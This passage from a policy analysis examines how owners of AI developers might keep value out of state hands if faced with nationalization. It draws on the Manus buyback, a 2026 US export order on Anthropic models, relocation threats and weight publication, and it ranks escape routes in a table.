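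Manus became independent again on September 1. Its earlier investors, including Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, had bought the shares back from Meta for $2 billion, according to market sources in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, including the new money. The founders were free to travel again, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026).

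Meta gave up Manus for $2 billion, roughly 57 percent of the $3.5 billion or so at which investors valued it two months later, excluding the new money they put in. The comparison is rough because resolving the dispute with Beijing may itself have raised Manus's value, and the business had also grown. Its annualized revenue had risen from $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million, according to a June report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

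China took no shares and paid nothing, so this was not a nationalization. But it did get a company that Chinese investors mostly own and that is hiring in Beijing again. The move abroad still partly worked, since in December 2026 Manus had more than a hundred staff in Singapore and operations in Japan and San Francisco. The founders had moved the code, the staff and the legal seat, but once two of them were back within Beijing's reach, they were no longer free to sell to whomever they liked.

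China has since made another exit like this harder. New rules on outbound investment let officials review a deal because of its technology, intellectual property or key staff, even if the company for sale is not Chinese, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*. Tom's Hardware reports that leading AI experts at private companies also need permission to travel abroad. Officials decide who needs permission partly by how important each person is to China's AI ambitions, so the restriction covers know-how that export rules could not keep in the country.

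### What could stop an American developer

The American government can't normally stop engineers from leaving the country, but it has shown that it can restrict a model within hours. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

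Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it turned off both models for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order had nothing to do with owners taking value out, but the same tool would also work against a developer that tried to send its weights to a foreign affiliate. The government needs no new law to use it and need not give warning. An official told Congress that the department had not consulted other agencies first, in a hearing that S&P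 Global (2026) covered.

Lawyers disagree about how far the power extends. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad. Sending the weights abroad is much closer to the ordinary meaning of an export, so even a successful challenge to the June order might not help owners who wanted to move a model.

Developers may still be able to move weights abroad before such an order arrives. The Biden administration issued a general rule on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. Commercial models also run in European and Asian data centers to serve local customers, so copies may already be abroad. But American cloud companies run many of those data centers and would have to obey an order from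 Washington.

An order that locks out foreign staff to keep the technology in the country could also drive away the people the government wants to retain. An engineer who may not use the model she helped build has good reason to look for another job, and she could take her know-how abroad.

A developer that moved abroad with a copy of its weights would still need computing power to run them and to train its next model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and that keeping up with the best developers costs 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. American companies design the best chips, and the US government already restricts where they can be exported. A team that left with a good model but few chips would probably fall behind within a year or two.

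When an American company gives intellectual property to a foreign affiliate it controls, the tax code treats the transfer as a sale paid for in royalties over time, so the company owes American tax on much of the profit it was trying to move. The company would also need to keep its American customers, and Congress could make it harder to sell to them from abroad.

### Threats to relocate

Developers have sometimes warned that they might leave, though not because of nationalization. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but within days he said that it had no plans to leave. Abiri cites the warning in describing how companies resist regulation. Leaving the EU would also have been much easier than moving out of the United States, because OpenAI would only have had to give up a foreign market.

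In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if opposition there blocked their plan to restructure the company. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The next month, California's attorney general let the restructuring go ahead, and OpenAI promised to stay.

Both warnings are weak evidence that a developer would move. OpenAI stayed both times, and a threat to leave can help a company by getting officials to soften a rule, even if the company wouldn't go. A company that seriously planned to leave before a takeover would have reason to keep quiet, since a public threat would invite an order like the one in June. New leases abroad, large chip orders by foreign affiliates, or transfers of senior staff to those affiliates would be stronger evidence.

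### Publishing the weights

Owners who could not keep a model might still deny the state exclusive control of it by publishing the weights. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model, and nobody could reverse the release. When Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers in 2023, someone posted the weights online within about a week, and Meta never managed to remove all the copies.

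Publishing a model does not extract value, because the owners receive nothing for it. If a developer published its best model, competitors would soon sell access to it for little more than the cost of running it. Suppose the model is worth $100 billion to its owners, and publishing it would leave them with $5 billion in other business. They would lose 95 percent of the value, so publishing makes financial sense only if they are at least 95 percent sure of a takeover without compensation. Even then, they would do better to license the model to someone first.

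People who care more about control than money might still publish a model's weights. A founder, or an employee with access to the weights, could see publication as the lesser evil if they believed that no government should have sole use of a powerful model. Owners might also threaten to publish to deter a takeover, but a government that believed the threat would have reason to send its officials in sooner.

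Much of the harm from publishing a model would fall on the rest of the world. People who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer cut off those who misuse it. In the tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and it completed the simulated attack once in ten tries. The strongest closed models, tested with some safeguards off, completed it six or seven times in ten. Publishing a model like those would give attackers a much better tool.

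American export rules generally don't cover published information, so an order would do little once the weights were published. Officials who learned of a planned release could try to block it. Companies also publish weights for ordinary reasons, as OpenAI did with two smaller models in August 2025, so publication alone would not show that the owners feared a takeover.

### Which routes owners would probably choose

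The ranking below is an inference from these cases and rules, since no one has observed an AI developer trying to escape nationalization. It starts with the routes that owners could most easily use to keep value for themselves.

| Route | Feasibility | Gain to owners | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. License technology to a partner that hires the leaders, then pay out the fee | High for a start-up; for a large developer, only in parts | High | High once the deal is signed |
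| 2. Shift chips, data or contracts to another company with the same owner | High, but few owners have a suitable company | High for the controlling owner; other shareholders lose | Low until accounts or a lawsuit reveal it |
| 3. Let key staff leave for a new firm | High | High for staff; low for shareholders unless they own part of the new firm | Medium |
| 4. Assign patents and code to a foreign affiliate | Medium, because of taxes and export controls | Medium | Low at first |
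| 5. Copy weights abroad secretly | Technically easy, but criminal if done without a required licence | Low, because the model ages and the owners can't sell it openly | Low until someone uses the copy |
| 6. Move the whole company | Low | Uncertain | Very high |
| 7. Publish the weights | Technically easy | Negative | Complete |

The order is least certain in the middle. The fourth route could be worth more than the third if the government's lawyers overlooked patents. A secret copy would be worth much more in a country that had plenty of chips and was willing to protect the copy's new owners. The Nexperia case suggests that owners might combine routes, by moving technical files first and later dismissing the people who understood them.

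Shareholders mostly lose when staff leave, but for the state this could be the most damaging way for value to leave the company. Freezing accounts or requiring export licences would not prevent it, though paying people to stay might. If a thousand people were essential to building Anthropic's next model, a bonus of $10 million each for staying would cost $10 billion, less than 1 percent of the company's valuation at its listing. Some would still refuse to work for the government, however much they were offered.
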